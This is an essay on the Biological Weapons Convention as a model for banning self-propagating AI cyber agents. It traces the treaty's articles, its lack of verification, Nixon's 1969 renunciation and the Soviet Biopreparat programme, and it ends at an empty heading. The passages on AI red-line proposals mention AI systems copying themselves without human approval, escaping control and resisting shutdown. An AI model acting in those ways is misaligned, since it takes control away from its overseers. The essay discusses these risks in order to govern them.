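# The Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent for banning self-propagating AI cyber agents

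## What does the Biological Weapons Convention ban, and what would a cyber version ban?

The Biological Weapons Convention commits states never to develop, make, store or acquire weapons that use disease-causing organisms or the poisons that living things produce. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. Diplomats negotiated it in Geneva and opened it for signature on 10 April 1972, and it entered into force on 26 March 1975. The UN disarmament office's page on the treaty lists 189 parties and four more states that have signed but not ratified (UNODA, *Biological Weapons Convention*). Kiribati became the 189th party in May 2025 (Lele, 2025, *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*).

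The Convention has no agreed procedures, such as inspections, for verifying that states comply. Governments are still discussing whether to add some. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists compliance and verification among seven subjects on which a working group is due to make recommendations to the treaty's next review conference, in 2027.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a sweeping ban on weapons that mostly work by multiplying, and nobody checks whether states comply. A treaty against self-spreading computer programs would look roughly the same if states agreed to one soon, so people who want limits on AI-driven hacking have a reason to study the Convention. They should start with its text, because the usual one-line description is wrong in ways that matter for the comparison.

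### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

The Convention's predecessor, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, banned the use of poisonous gases and bacteriological weapons in war. It left states free to develop, produce and stockpile them. *The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding) points out that the Protocol also did not define these weapons precisely. Many of the states that joined reserved the right to respond in kind to a biological attack, so for them the Protocol amounted to a promise not to use biological weapons first.

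Under Article I of the Convention, each party promises never under any circumstances to develop, make, store, obtain or keep biological agents or toxins whose type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The article also covers weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes. It does not list use among the forbidden acts, but UNODA says the treaty "effectively prohibits" use. The reasoning is that a state that may never hold a weapon has none to use, and that the Geneva Protocol still applies.

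Article I bans biological agents according to the holder's purpose and the quantity held, rather than listing forbidden germs. Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion. Under it, a laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but a plant may not produce the same bacterium by the tonne when there is no medical demand for it. The drafters needed a rule like this because nearly everything in the field is dual use, meaning it can be used for both peaceful and hostile ends.

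Bijl and colleagues think the rule has aged well because it still covers gene drives (genetic changes that push themselves through a wild population) and pathogens designed with AI, which nobody had in mind in 1972. A list would have needed constant amendment. But they also see two drawbacks to a rule about purpose. An accuser has to prove intent, which is nearly impossible from outside, and states can disagree about what the treaty covers. When Cuba accused the United States in 1996 of spreading a crop pest, the insect *Thrips palmi*, from an aircraft, Denmark and the Netherlands said the Convention did not cover insects.

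The next three articles close the obvious ways round Article I:

- Article II obliges each party to destroy what it holds or divert it to peaceful purposes.
- Article III forbids handing such weapons over, and also forbids helping or encouraging anyone else to make or acquire them.
- Article IV obliges each government to take whatever national measures it needs to prevent such weapons anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. In practice that means criminal law and rules for laboratories.

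Under Article X, parties undertake to exchange equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes as fully as they can. This commitment has always been in tension with Article III. NTI reports that at the working group's August 2026 session, some delegations pressed for easier access to biological materials and know-how, while others defended their right to refuse risky transfers. The treaty has no end date, but a party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

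### Which of these weapons spread

The Biological Weapons Convention bans some weapons that cannot copy themselves, although people sometimes describe it as a ban on self-replicating weapons. Toxins, which it bans alongside germs, are the clearest example. Living things make botulinum toxin and ricin, but once extracted, these poisons are just chemicals and cannot multiply after release.

A biological agent is a living organism or virus that causes disease by multiplying in the body it infects. Only some agents can also spread from one host to the next. An agent is self-propagating if it can do so without further action by the person who released it.

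Anthrax replicates but barely propagates. The bacterium multiplies in the body and can kill, but a person sick with anthrax hardly ever infects another. An attacker therefore has to reach the targets directly, as German saboteurs did in the First World War. According to Lele, German agents infected livestock bound for the Allied armies from five neutral countries, including Romania, Argentina and the United States. The programme cost the Allies a few thousand animals and had little effect on the war.

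Smallpox spreads through droplets when a patient coughs or sneezes, and the virus can survive on clothing and bedding. Someone who releases it can choose the first victims but can't control who is infected after that.

In computing, the counterpart of smallpox is the worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without a user's help. Other weapons covered by the Convention also have counterparts. A program that an intruder places on one machine to wipe its disk is like a toxin, because it damages only that machine. Malware that copies itself through the files of one computer but never spreads to another is closer to anthrax.

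So a cyber treaty as broad as the Convention would have to cover most hostile software, whether or not it spreads by itself. States that routinely break into one another's networks would be very unlikely to sign it. A ban limited to self-propagating weapons would be much narrower, corresponding to only one part of what the Convention forbids. This also limits what we can conclude from the Convention's record, because a government that gave up anthrax gave up a weapon it could aim, within limits, and giving up a worm is a different and perhaps smaller sacrifice.

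### AI cyber agents and the propagation ban

Worms are decades old and need no artificial intelligence. A newer worry is AI cyber agents, which plan and carry out steps of a computer intrusion by themselves. Definitions in the literature vary mostly in how much independence and skill they require. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, use "military AI cyber agents" only for military systems that are fully autonomous. In the design they outline, a state sponsor supplies a goal, such as disrupting another country's election, and a planning module assigns tasks to specialised modules and decides when to strike. An article in Just Security takes the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" from a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and uses it for systems that can run operations as well as sophisticated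 criminal groups can.

Neither definition requires the agent to spread. An AI cyber agent can run on its owner's servers and break into one network after another without copying itself to any of them, and it stops if those servers are switched off. Dubber and Lazar treat replication as a separate property, one of several that turn a limited security problem into a possible catastrophe. They argue that a rogue armed drone soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, while software needs neither and can copy itself and keep running. A conventional worm tries only the few ways in that its author gave it, and fails once owners have closed them. An agent that both spreads and plans is more worrying because it might find others.

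A propagation ban is a proposed rule against developing or releasing self-propagating cyber weapons, including AI agents. The table shows what one might look like if its drafters modeled it on the Convention.

| Part of a propagation ban | What it would copy | Where the copy fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop, make or keep self-propagating cyber weapons | Article I, the forbidden acts | Spreading is one feature of a program, which an author can add late |
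| Judge a program by its purpose | Article I, the general purpose criterion | Quantity reveals nothing |
| Delete existing weapons or turn them over to defensive research | Article II | Nobody can show that the last copy has gone |
| No transfer of code or AI models, and no help to others | Article III | Code that leaks once stays available |
| National laws that bind companies and individuals | Article IV | Few difficulties on paper |
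| No release | Geneva Protocol of 1925 | The Protocol covers war, and states use malware in peacetime |

In biology, quantity is often the best clue to purpose, because no vaccine programme needs tonnes of anthrax. Software is so easy to copy that one stored copy of a worm is as useful as a million. A cyber version of the criterion would therefore lose its quantity test and rely more on its other test, the type of software. This may matter less than it seems, because a routine that pushes a program onto strangers' machines has some innocent uses, but far fewer than a culture of bacteria has.

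### Two hard cases for the peaceful exemption

Wild animals are difficult to vaccinate because they are hard to reach. Health authorities in Europe have vaccinated foxes against rabies by scattering baits, which works but takes repeated campaigns over large areas. A few researchers have tried contagious vaccines, so that a treated animal passes protection on to animals nobody has caught. Around 1999, Spanish scientists tested one on wild rabbits on a small island off Menorca, against two diseases that were killing them. They later found antibodies in about half of the rabbits they had not injected. The vaccine never came into general use.

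Article I permits this because the purpose is clearly prophylactic, and the Convention has no rule against spreading as such. Still, the scientists released an engineered virus that they meant to spread beyond their control, and a neighbouring country would have had to take their word for what it did. Countries can also view the same purpose differently. Spain wants more wild rabbits, while Australia has for decades released rabbit diseases to keep numbers down, and a vaccine that reached Australia would do damage there.

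The computing case is Welchia, a worm released in August 2003. At the time, another worm, Blaster, was infecting Windows computers through a flaw for which Microsoft had released a patch in July. Welchia got in through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to download and install the patch, and then searched for other machines to infect. Its author set it to remove itself in 2004. The computers' owners had not agreed to any of this, and the traffic from Welchia's searches clogged networks.

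If drafters copied the general purpose criterion word for word, the Welchia worm would probably be legal, since its apparent purpose was protective. Other worms would probably be legal too if their makers added a repair function and claimed the same motive, and states would have a strong incentive to do this.

The alternative is to ban release whatever its purpose but keep the peaceful exemption for study, so that researchers may hold a worm on a sealed network to learn how to stop it. This would be stricter than the Convention, but probably easier to apply. Investigators can often tell from the affected machines whether a program spread to computers without their owners' consent, but they cannot determine the author's motive from those machines.

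The stricter rule seems to have only a small downside. Software makers already send fixes from their own servers to every customer who accepts updates, so those fixes do not need to spread by themselves. The rule would hurt the owners of machines that nobody updates, which is the group Welchia reached. If automated attacks on such machines become common enough, somebody will argue for a protective worm again, and the argument will deserve consideration.

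### Who has proposed something like it

Several groups have come close to proposing a propagation ban. The best known effort is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter that campaigners launched at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines with robust enforcement, meaning prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that the signatories consider too dangerous to permit at all. More than 200 prominent people signed at the start. According to the campaign's website, the number later passed 300, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes.

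The letter does not specify any red lines. Segerie, one of the organisers, acknowledged in an online exchange with a critic that they had put the specific examples in an FAQ. *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance* reports two relevant examples, a ban on the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure and a ban on deploying AI systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. The campaigners also want any treaty to include robust, auditable verification, which the Convention never had.

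Together the two examples cover much of a propagation ban, but each leaves a gap. The cyber example covers only release, so a state could still build such agents and keep them in reserve. The Geneva Protocol left the same gap for biological weapons, and the Convention was meant to close it. The replication example exempts copying that a human has authorised, so it would not cover a self-propagating weapon that a military launches deliberately.

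Earlier proposals contain the same exemption. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came from a series of meetings between scientists from China and Western countries, would bar any AI system from copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance. It would separately bar systems that can autonomously carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks. This second ban is in one respect broader than a propagation ban, since it applies whether or not the system spreads. Because it is based on what a system can do, it would also cover agents that a state had built but never released. The World Economic Forum (2025) likewise gave "unauthorized self-replication" and breaking into computer systems as separate examples of red lines.

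*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, draws a distinction that could fix the exemption. Some red lines restrict what people may do with an AI system. Others restrict the system's own behaviour, and developers must build it so that it never crosses the line, even when a user orders it to. A behavioural red line against self-propagation would apply to an agent under military command as well as to one that has escaped human control. However, the post's own example of self-replication covers only copying without human approval. The post also notes that self-replication should be easier to define than a vague fault such as "power-seeking", because it consists of actions that a tester can identify.

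At a closed-door meeting in London in December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries tried to turn the Global Call into specific prohibitions. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), the organisers' account, classifies AI systems that attempt to replicate themselves as a loss-of-control risk, along with systems that resist being shut down. It treats offensive cyber capabilities as a separate domain. The organisers caution that the ideas in it do not represent full consensus.

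Nearly all of these proposals make that division, which is why none of them is a propagation ban. They treat copying as something an AI system does against its owner's wishes, and hacking as something people do with AI. A weapon that a state deliberately sends out to copy itself fits only partly into each category.

*Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations*, a paper from the European think tank interface, proposes seven "red flags" for recognising irresponsible operations, one of which is lacking or losing operational control. A worm that spreads beyond its makers' control would plainly qualify. But a red flag is a ground for criticism and doesn't prohibit anything. The UN already has a voluntary norm (a standard of conduct that states expect one another to keep) against damaging critical infrastructure, and interface considers the existing norms too ambiguous to guide anyone in practice.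 A commentary in Lawfare was sceptical about some of the other flags, such as planting access in civilian networks ahead of a conflict, because states do these things whenever they think they can get away with it.

No state appears to have formally proposed a propagation ban. The closest governments have come is a much vaguer pledge not to proliferate "information weapons", in a draft code of conduct that China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent to the UN General Assembly in 2011. The sponsors removed the phrase from the revised version they circulated in 2015.

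## Why did states accept a ban that nobody could check?

The United States had already decided to destroy its biological weapons before serious bargaining over the Convention began, so it gave up little by joining a ban, even if other countries cheated. This explains much of why it accepted the ban, but not why it had given up the weapons in the first place. People who have studied that earlier decision disagree about whether officials thought biological weapons were useless or dangerously cheap.

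### Nixon's renunciation

In early 1969 the United States held lethal biological agents, agents meant to make people ill without killing them, and plant diseases for destroying crops. It also had about 30,000 tons of chemical agents. Officials usually discussed the two arsenals together as "CBW", for chemical and biological warfare. Melvin Laird, President Nixon's defence secretary, objected that the label lumped together two separate programmes and asked for an immediate review of both. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, then recommended a government-wide study, according to the declassified papers in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

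A review group of senior officials received a first version at the end of October and sent it back for changes. According to minutes released by the Nixon Library (2019), one change was to treat a British draft treaty on biological weapons as a separate policy issue.

On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defence. He said the consequences of such weapons were massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable. His formal order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (Office of the Historian, 1969), also told officials to stop using the term CBW (chemical and biological warfare) and to refer instead to a chemical warfare programme and a biological research programme.

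The announcement did not mention toxins, and the armed forces hoped to keep them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, later told the journalist David Hoffman in emails that Laird wanted to keep toxins if chemists could make them without living organisms. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep them however they were made, according to the same emails (*nixon decision of 1969*, 2010). Nixon gave up all toxins in February 1970. The introduction to Statecraft's interview with Meselson, *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, credits him with persuading Nixon.

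### The British draft and the Soviet change of mind

Britain had begun work on a treaty before Nixon took office. In August 1968 it gave the disarmament committee in Geneva a working paper on microbiological warfare, which is included in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1969). It followed with a full draft convention in the summer of 1969. Britain wanted to address biological weapons before gas, because armies had used gas on a large scale and several still relied on it. It also accepted that ordinary inspection would not work for biology, because so much of the field has both peaceful and military uses.

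Instead of verification, Britain proposed a procedure for investigating complaints. A state that believed it had been attacked with biological weapons could complain to the UN Secretary-General, who would investigate and report to the Security Council. Britain attached a draft resolution in which the Council would instruct the Secretary-General to be ready for such complaints. Because the Council would vote on this once, before anyone had made an accusation, no permanent member could later veto a particular inquiry.

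The British draft's investigation procedure covered only complaints that a state had used biological weapons. A complaint that a state was secretly developing or producing them would go to the Security Council, which could decide whether to investigate. The division made some sense, because an attack leaves patients and samples for a visiting team to examine, while outsiders can see very little of a secret factory. But it meant that even the British draft offered little protection against a state that secretly built an arsenal and never used it.

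For nearly two years the Soviet Union criticised the British draft and insisted that a single treaty cover both chemical and biological weapons. On 30 March 1971 it gave way and submitted a draft on biological weapons and toxins alone. Michael Guhin, who handled the subject on Kissinger's staff, reported the same day that on first reading it looked very similar to the British draft (*Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*). The *Communist Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971) had nine sponsors, all Soviet republics or allies. A week later, a correspondent at the United Nations Office at Geneva (1971) wrote to Meselson that the Eastern countries had "come over" to the American and British view. The New Zealand newspaper Press, in *Germ warfare pact nearer* (1971), called the Soviet move a sudden change in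 policy.

Moscow's reasons for changing its position are still unclear, and the Soviet Union went on to build a much larger programme in secret. American officials seem to have treated the change mainly as an opportunity. William Rogers, the secretary of state, wrote to Nixon about it on 23 April, and *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* records that Nixon approved moving ahead promptly. On 5 August the United States submitted a draft, and the Soviet Union and six allies submitted an identical one (Office of the Historian, *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling*, 1971). On 28 September twelve delegations, including Britain, Canada, Italy and the Netherlands, put forward a joint text (*United Nations*, 1971). The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1971), as the Geneva committee was by then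 called, annexed it to its report to the General Assembly.

Negotiators took six months to get from the Soviet draft to the agreed text. Britain wanted the treaty to ban use explicitly and to give the Secretary-General the power to investigate, but it lost both provisions during the negotiations. The Soviet side said an explicit ban on use would undercut the Geneva Protocol.

### Consultation and complaint

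Two remedies remained. Under Article V of the *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling* (1972), parties undertake "to consult one another and to cooperate in solving any problems", either directly or through procedures within the United Nations. The article sets no deadline and no standard for a satisfactory answer, so a suspected state can meet its accusers, deny everything and still claim to have consulted.

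Under Article VI, a party that finds another party in breach may complain to the Security Council. The complaint should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity" and a request that the Council consider it. If the Council starts an investigation, every party undertakes to cooperate with it, and the Council must tell the parties the results.

The second remedy has two weaknesses. A state needs good evidence before it complains, but the best evidence is usually inside the accused state's laboratories, where only an investigation could reach it. The Council must also agree to investigate, which takes nine of its fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto the proposal.

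A permanent member of the Security Council can't use its veto to keep a complaint off the agenda, because that vote is procedural, but it can veto an investigation. The great powers declared in 1945 that the veto would apply to investigations, since an inquiry might begin a chain of events that ended in enforcement. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, but Council members have seldom applied that rule, and an ally could cast the veto instead.

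The permanent members of the Security Council can use their vetoes to protect themselves and their allies from an inquiry. Three of them, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, had to ratify the treaty before it could enter into force, and each could block an inquiry into its own conduct. France was the only permanent member in the Western alliance that refused to sign in 1972, and it objected to the lack of international control.

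Brown and Friedman argue in *A Cyber Warfare Convention?* that Cold War mistrust kept the negotiators from agreeing on something stronger. They also point out that inspections risk exposing a state's secrets in other fields, and that defensive research is hard to tell apart from offensive research. States without biological weapons had less reason to hold out for inspections, because they gave up nothing by joining. The treaty also bound every party to the same standard, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep nuclear weapons.

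### The case that the weapons were not worth having

The best evidence of what American officials thought is a ten-page paper that National Security Council staff wrote for the October 1969 meeting, now public as the Office of the Historian's *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*. They concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility", and gave three reasons:

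- Commanders could not rely on the weapons or confine their effects, even over a large target area.
- In an all-out war the weapons would probably be redundant, because both sides would be using nuclear weapons.
- Everything took too long. The United States would have to notice that it was under attack, deliver a counterattack and then wait for the enemy population to fall ill.

The staff saw slightly more use for agents that only made people sick. They could imagine a military advantage in using them to strike first against an unprepared enemy who could not hit back, but they saw no value in them for deterrence or retaliation.

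They then set out the government's options, which ranged from keeping a full arsenal to keeping only defensive research. The Office of the Secretary of Defense recommended the last of these, and every other agency except the Joint Chiefs agreed. The staff thought the larger options would do serious political damage and bring almost no military benefit.

The same paper treats chemical weapons differently. If an enemy used nerve gas, a reply in kind would force the enemy's troops to fight in masks and heavy protective clothing too. The staff recorded arguments on both sides, but Laird's office wanted to keep a chemical deterrent, and Nixon kept one, promising only not to use chemical weapons first. In the same review, officials gave up biological weapons, for which they could find no use.

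The paper has very little on checking whether others complied. The staff wrote that once the government chose defensive research, the basic question of whether it could support the British treaty was settled. Verification appears only in a list of matters to consider when deciding whether to support it. Washington decided about the weapons first, and then had a treaty available that required nothing more.

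Fred Iklé, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Senate when it considered ratification in 1974 that compliance was difficult to verify in relatively closed societies, particularly when it came to development (*Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*). He still thought the treaty was in America's interest. The military value of the weapons was "dubious at best", he said, so the ban did not deny the United States a workable option, and "verifiability is therefore less important". He added that biological weapons were morally repugnant and that wide membership could discourage a misguided competition in them.

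Iklé was arguing for ratification and had reason to play the weapons down. He said that no military experience with them existed, although Japan had used them against China during the Second World War. But he was also in an unusually strong position, because the United States had already destroyed its whole stockpile and converted its production facilities to peaceful uses. Since it had given up the weapons, even an unreliable promise from other countries not to make them was worth having, and Iklé said that the United States would lose that legal promise if the Senate refused to ratify.

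This argument is incomplete, because a weapon that the United States considers useless may still appeal to another state. That state would gain from an unchecked ban that disarmed its rivals. The United States could tolerate this risk because it had nuclear weapons and did not plan to answer a biological attack with biological ones anyway.

### The case that they were too cheap

Meselson and others put more weight on the risk of proliferation. They argue that the United States had little need for biological weapons because it already had more reliable means of doing what its military required, while poorer countries did not. By continuing to develop the weapons, Americans would show other governments how to acquire a means of mass killing that they could not otherwise afford. A country with a large nuclear arsenal had a great deal to lose if that happened, so it had much to gain from a rule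 that barred every country from having them.

Jonathan Tucker, an arms control specialist, took a similar view in "Biological warfare", his review in *Issues in Science and Technology* of Ed Regis's book on the American programme. He thought it plausible that defence planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb". Tucker wrote that secret field trials had shown the weapons could kill on a large scale, and that Nixon's renunciation sent other countries the misleading message that such weapons weren't worth the effort. *A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker 2002), the fullest study of the decision, examines how the administration reached it and some of its unintended consequences. Tucker has written elsewhere that the official review found no compelling military advantage in the weapons. That finding is compatible with his suspicion that the message was misleading, since a weapon can work and still add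 nothing to an arsenal that already has hydrogen bombs.

The field trials are the most contested part of this history. Hoffman told Meselson in 2010 that he had read several thousand pages of original reports on tests in the Pacific and Alaska during the 1960s. According to those reports, the Americans had spread live agents over up to 7,000 square kilometres, achieved infectious doses across wide areas, and calculated that casualties in a populated area would be high. If the reports are right, "unpredictable" described the army's weapons poorly.

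There are reasons to doubt the reports. Hoffman noted that their author had worked on the programme and probably wanted it to look successful. Meselson had heard from a colleague, but never checked, that an army general with inside knowledge considered the reports inaccurate and the tests unsatisfactory. Hoffman then found a memo about an error in the programme's standard casualty estimates. Twelve of thirty tables were wrong, some by a factor of ten, and the programme had relied on these numbers from 1957 until it closed. Meselson wondered whether somebody had selected or even falsified data to match the faulty predictions.

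It is also unclear whether the trials influenced Nixon. Richard Garwin, a physicist on the President's Science Advisory Committee, told Hoffman that the committee had seen all the results. Guhin, who had assembled the papers for the decision, thought Nixon might have received a summary but had decided on larger grounds. Meselson agreed, doubting that Nixon would have paid the tests much attention if he knew of them at all. He thought Nixon more likely saw biological weapons as something that would make the world harder to manage. No documents support the theory that the White House rushed to outlaw the weapons after learning that they worked, and Meselson did not support it either.

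Nixon's warning that biological weapons could have uncontrollable consequences, including global epidemics, also fits the American arsenal poorly. Tucker objected in Issues in Science and Technology that the risk of epidemics was a red herring, because none of the American agents spread from person to person. The United States defended its decision partly with an argument that applies to contagious agents like smallpox, although the weapons it gave up were closer to anthrax.

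But the worry about control predated the speech. When the army proposed the Pacific tests under President Kennedy, scientific advisers objected that wind or contaminated birds might carry disease to South America and establish it there. The army responded with experiments on shearwaters, a kind of seabird, which suggested that the germs would weaken over such a flight. The Smithsonian Institution surveyed the test area to find the season when the fewest birds crossed it. The White House eventually allowed the tests. An agent that doesn't spread between people may still establish itself in wild animals, and nobody could rule that out in advance.

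### How far apart the two readings are

Asking who would have found the weapons useful resolves much of the disagreement. The staff who saw no clear military use for them in 1969 also described them as relatively inexpensive and wrote that virtually any industrial nation could produce them. They put the annual cost of replacing 16 tons of decayed wheat rust, a crop disease, at $800,000. They warned that a secret attack could kill large parts of the American population, and that the government would be unlikely to detect it or identify the attacker. The staff stated all the premises of Meselson's argument but did not draw his conclusion in that summary, and they knew of no country that considered biological weapons important to its security.

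Their verdict of "no clearly defined military utility" was about the United States. At least one of their three reasons, redundancy in a nuclear war, would not apply to a country without nuclear weapons. Brown and Friedman find some support for this in other governments' behaviour. Britain and France abandoned their biological programmes once they had nuclear weapons. During the 1970s and 1980s, dozens of mostly poorer countries sought chemical or biological weapons as a substitute for nuclear ones. That count includes both kinds of weapon, however, and many of those countries probably wanted chemical ones.

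Politics also mattered. The United States was being criticized at home and abroad for using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, and its ambassador to the United Nations complained in 1969 that an unsettled policy would put his delegation in considerable difficulty. According to the State Department's introduction to the papers (Office of the Historian), Nixon meant the renunciation to pave the way for ratifying the Geneva Protocol and for a biological treaty. Giving up weapons that few officials wanted was an easy way to win some goodwill. Politics probably affected the timing, but it would hardly have been enough to bring about the renunciation if the armed forces had been able to show that they needed the weapons.

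On balance, the documents support the first reading of the decision to give up biological weapons. Officials gave them up mainly because they saw little use for them, and fear of proliferation was at most a supporting reason in the papers now public. The second reading better explains why a nuclear power would want a treaty in addition to its own renunciation, and Iklé's third reason, about discouraging competition, supports that reading.

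The reason states accepted the Convention matters for any other proposal to ban a weapon without checks. If they accepted it because biological weapons were useless, the precedent covers only useless weapons, since a government gives up nothing and has little reason to cheat. If powerful states accepted it because the weapons were cheap enough for others to acquire, an unchecked ban is possible even for a weapon that works, provided the leading states have something better and fear what others would do with the banned weapon. But such a ban would appeal least to the states it is meant to restrain, because they have no substitute, so their signatures should reassure us less.

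A weapon that is both cheap and useful to the leading powers is harder still to ban. They would have to give up something they valued while trusting everyone else to do the same, and neither account of 1969 explains why they would. Chemical weapons are the nearest case, at least in usefulness. Negotiating a ban on them took 24 years, by Brown and Friedman's count, and the treaty that entered into force in 1997 included declarations, routine inspections and the right to demand a surprise inspection. Iklé had warned the senators not to take the Biological Weapons Convention's limited verifiability as a precedent for other arms agreements "where these special conditions would not obtain".

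## How did the Soviet Union cheat, and how was it found out?

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 while preparing to enlarge a biological weapons programme it had run since 1928. When it ratified the treaty in 1975, it declared that it had no such weapons. After an accident, Western governments had strong grounds for suspicion from early 1980, but they did not learn the programme's size until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

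Most of what outsiders know about the Soviet programme comes from people who worked on its civilian side, because the military archives remain closed. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed many of them for *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), the fullest history. None of these scientists ranked high enough to know how the leadership made decisions, so we know far less about its motives than about the work in the laboratories.

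### Biopreparat

By the late 1960s the Soviet programme was in poor shape. It was mainly military, with institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Its scientists had made weapons from diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox, using traditional methods of breeding and selecting strains. Igor Domaradskij, a microbiologist who later worked on the civilian side, said the programme achieved so little in these years that the military command considered closing it. One faction in the defence ministry thought the growing nuclear arsenal made it unnecessary.

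Sometime between 1969 and 1971, the Soviet leadership chose to pursue biological weapons rather than give them up. According to Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016), a top-secret order of 1971 gave priority to military biotechnology and called for a new organisation, Biopreparat. A recent director of one of the institutes that did the work dated the first of three government decrees to 1973, and Biopreparat grew from about then. It was officially a civilian body in the pharmaceutical industry, but it reported to the 15th Directorate of the General Staff, which directed the programme. Its main weapons project used genetic engineering to help known diseases evade vaccines, antibiotics and detectors. A parallel project under the agriculture ministry worked on diseases of crops and livestock.

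Estimates of Biopreparat's size depend on what people count. Leitenberg's slides on the book, posted by the University of Maryland (2013), list five main institutes and plants and 40 smaller facilities. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, similarly describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan in *Biohazard*. Jonathan Tucker, in *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology), counts nearly 50 institutes and plants, plus five military ones, but he includes sites that belonged to the Academy of Sciences and two ministries.

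The staff figures are less reliable. A review of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, quoted on the bookseller Abbey's page for the book, gives "as many as 65,000 people" for the years 1928 to 1992. That number appears to cover both the military and civilian branches, and the review does not make clear whether it is a peak or a total for the whole period. One Biopreparat institute, the virus centre at Koltsovo in Siberia, had 4,200 employees.

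Nobody has a good figure for how much the Soviet Union produced, partly because much of its capacity was in plants built to start production only if war approached. The University of Maryland slides show a 20,000-litre fermenter at one of the largest plants, Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. They also quote a May 1990 memorandum to Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, according to which the armed forces had twelve "recipes", meaning prepared agents, and the means to use them in 1985.

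Leitenberg and Zilinskas disagree with Alibek about how much the Soviet program achieved. Alibek wrote that Biopreparat was more successful than the Kremlin had dared to hope, and he described work on loading biological agents into long-range missiles. Leitenberg states in his slides that no such intercontinental missile existed. Engineers began designing one in the 1970s but never finished. Alibek did not mention the weapon when American officials debriefed him, and American intelligence does not believe it existed.

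The two historians also found that every agent the Soviet Union stockpiled came from the older programme and had not been genetically modified. The engineered strains were ready only around 1990, when the Soviet Union was falling apart. Alibek is a first-hand witness to Biopreparat's laboratories, but the military handled delivery, so his evidence about missiles deserves less weight.

### Why the leadership agreed to it

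Biologists proposed the expansion, and they seem to have wanted the money more than the weapons. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whom Stalin and Khrushchev protected, had kept modern genetics out of Soviet science until 1964, and Soviet biology was far behind. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist and one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, wanted to catch up. In 1970 or early 1971 he sent the party's Central Committee a memorandum arguing that the new techniques should be applied to weapons. He is supposed to have said that nobody would pay for ten drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas allows that the quotation may be apocryphal. Most of the scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov was the one who persuaded the leadership.

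He also had an ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who had directed the military programme since the 1950s and had to defend it against colleagues who thought it useless. A new technology, with a prominent scientist to vouch for it, gave Smirnov the argument he needed.

Lobbying explains who asked for the programme, but not why the General Staff agreed to it. White House staff had called biological weapons redundant in an all-out nuclear war, but according to the former scientists, Soviet planners wanted them to use against survivors. A press report carried by the Society of Environmental Journalists describes waves of plague that were to follow the nuclear bombs onto American cities.

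A significant proportion of the scientists named China as the target instead. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on the border in 1969, and China's army could draw on a far larger population. Zilinskas points out that the two targets called for different diseases. A contagious disease such as smallpox could in theory be used against the United States, because an ocean separated it from the Soviet Union. Using one against China would have been reckless, because it could easily have spread to neighbouring countries, so an agent that did not pass between people made more sense.

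Zilinskas calls these accounts educated guesses, because none of the people he interviewed had the clearance to see a war plan. The accounts also don't match the known hardware well. The aircraft that carried the spray tanks were medium-range bombers, and without a missile the Soviet Union had no obvious way to attack American cities with these weapons. Leitenberg found no battlefield weapon either. He suggests that if the target was neither the United States nor China, it must have been Europe, but he lists the question as unresolved. He also says there may never have been much of a plan, and the arms industry may have kept building because nobody outside a small circle could tell it to stop.

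The treaty may have made the programme more attractive. Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision to pursue it, including the high chance of keeping it secret. The United States had closed its programme and the Convention had no inspectors, so cheating offered a one-sided advantage at little risk. Leitenberg's slides cite Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, for the view that Moscow's signature was plain deception. However, the Soviet Union couldn't use the weapons as a deterrent while it denied having them.

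### Belief in American cheating, and the American deception operation

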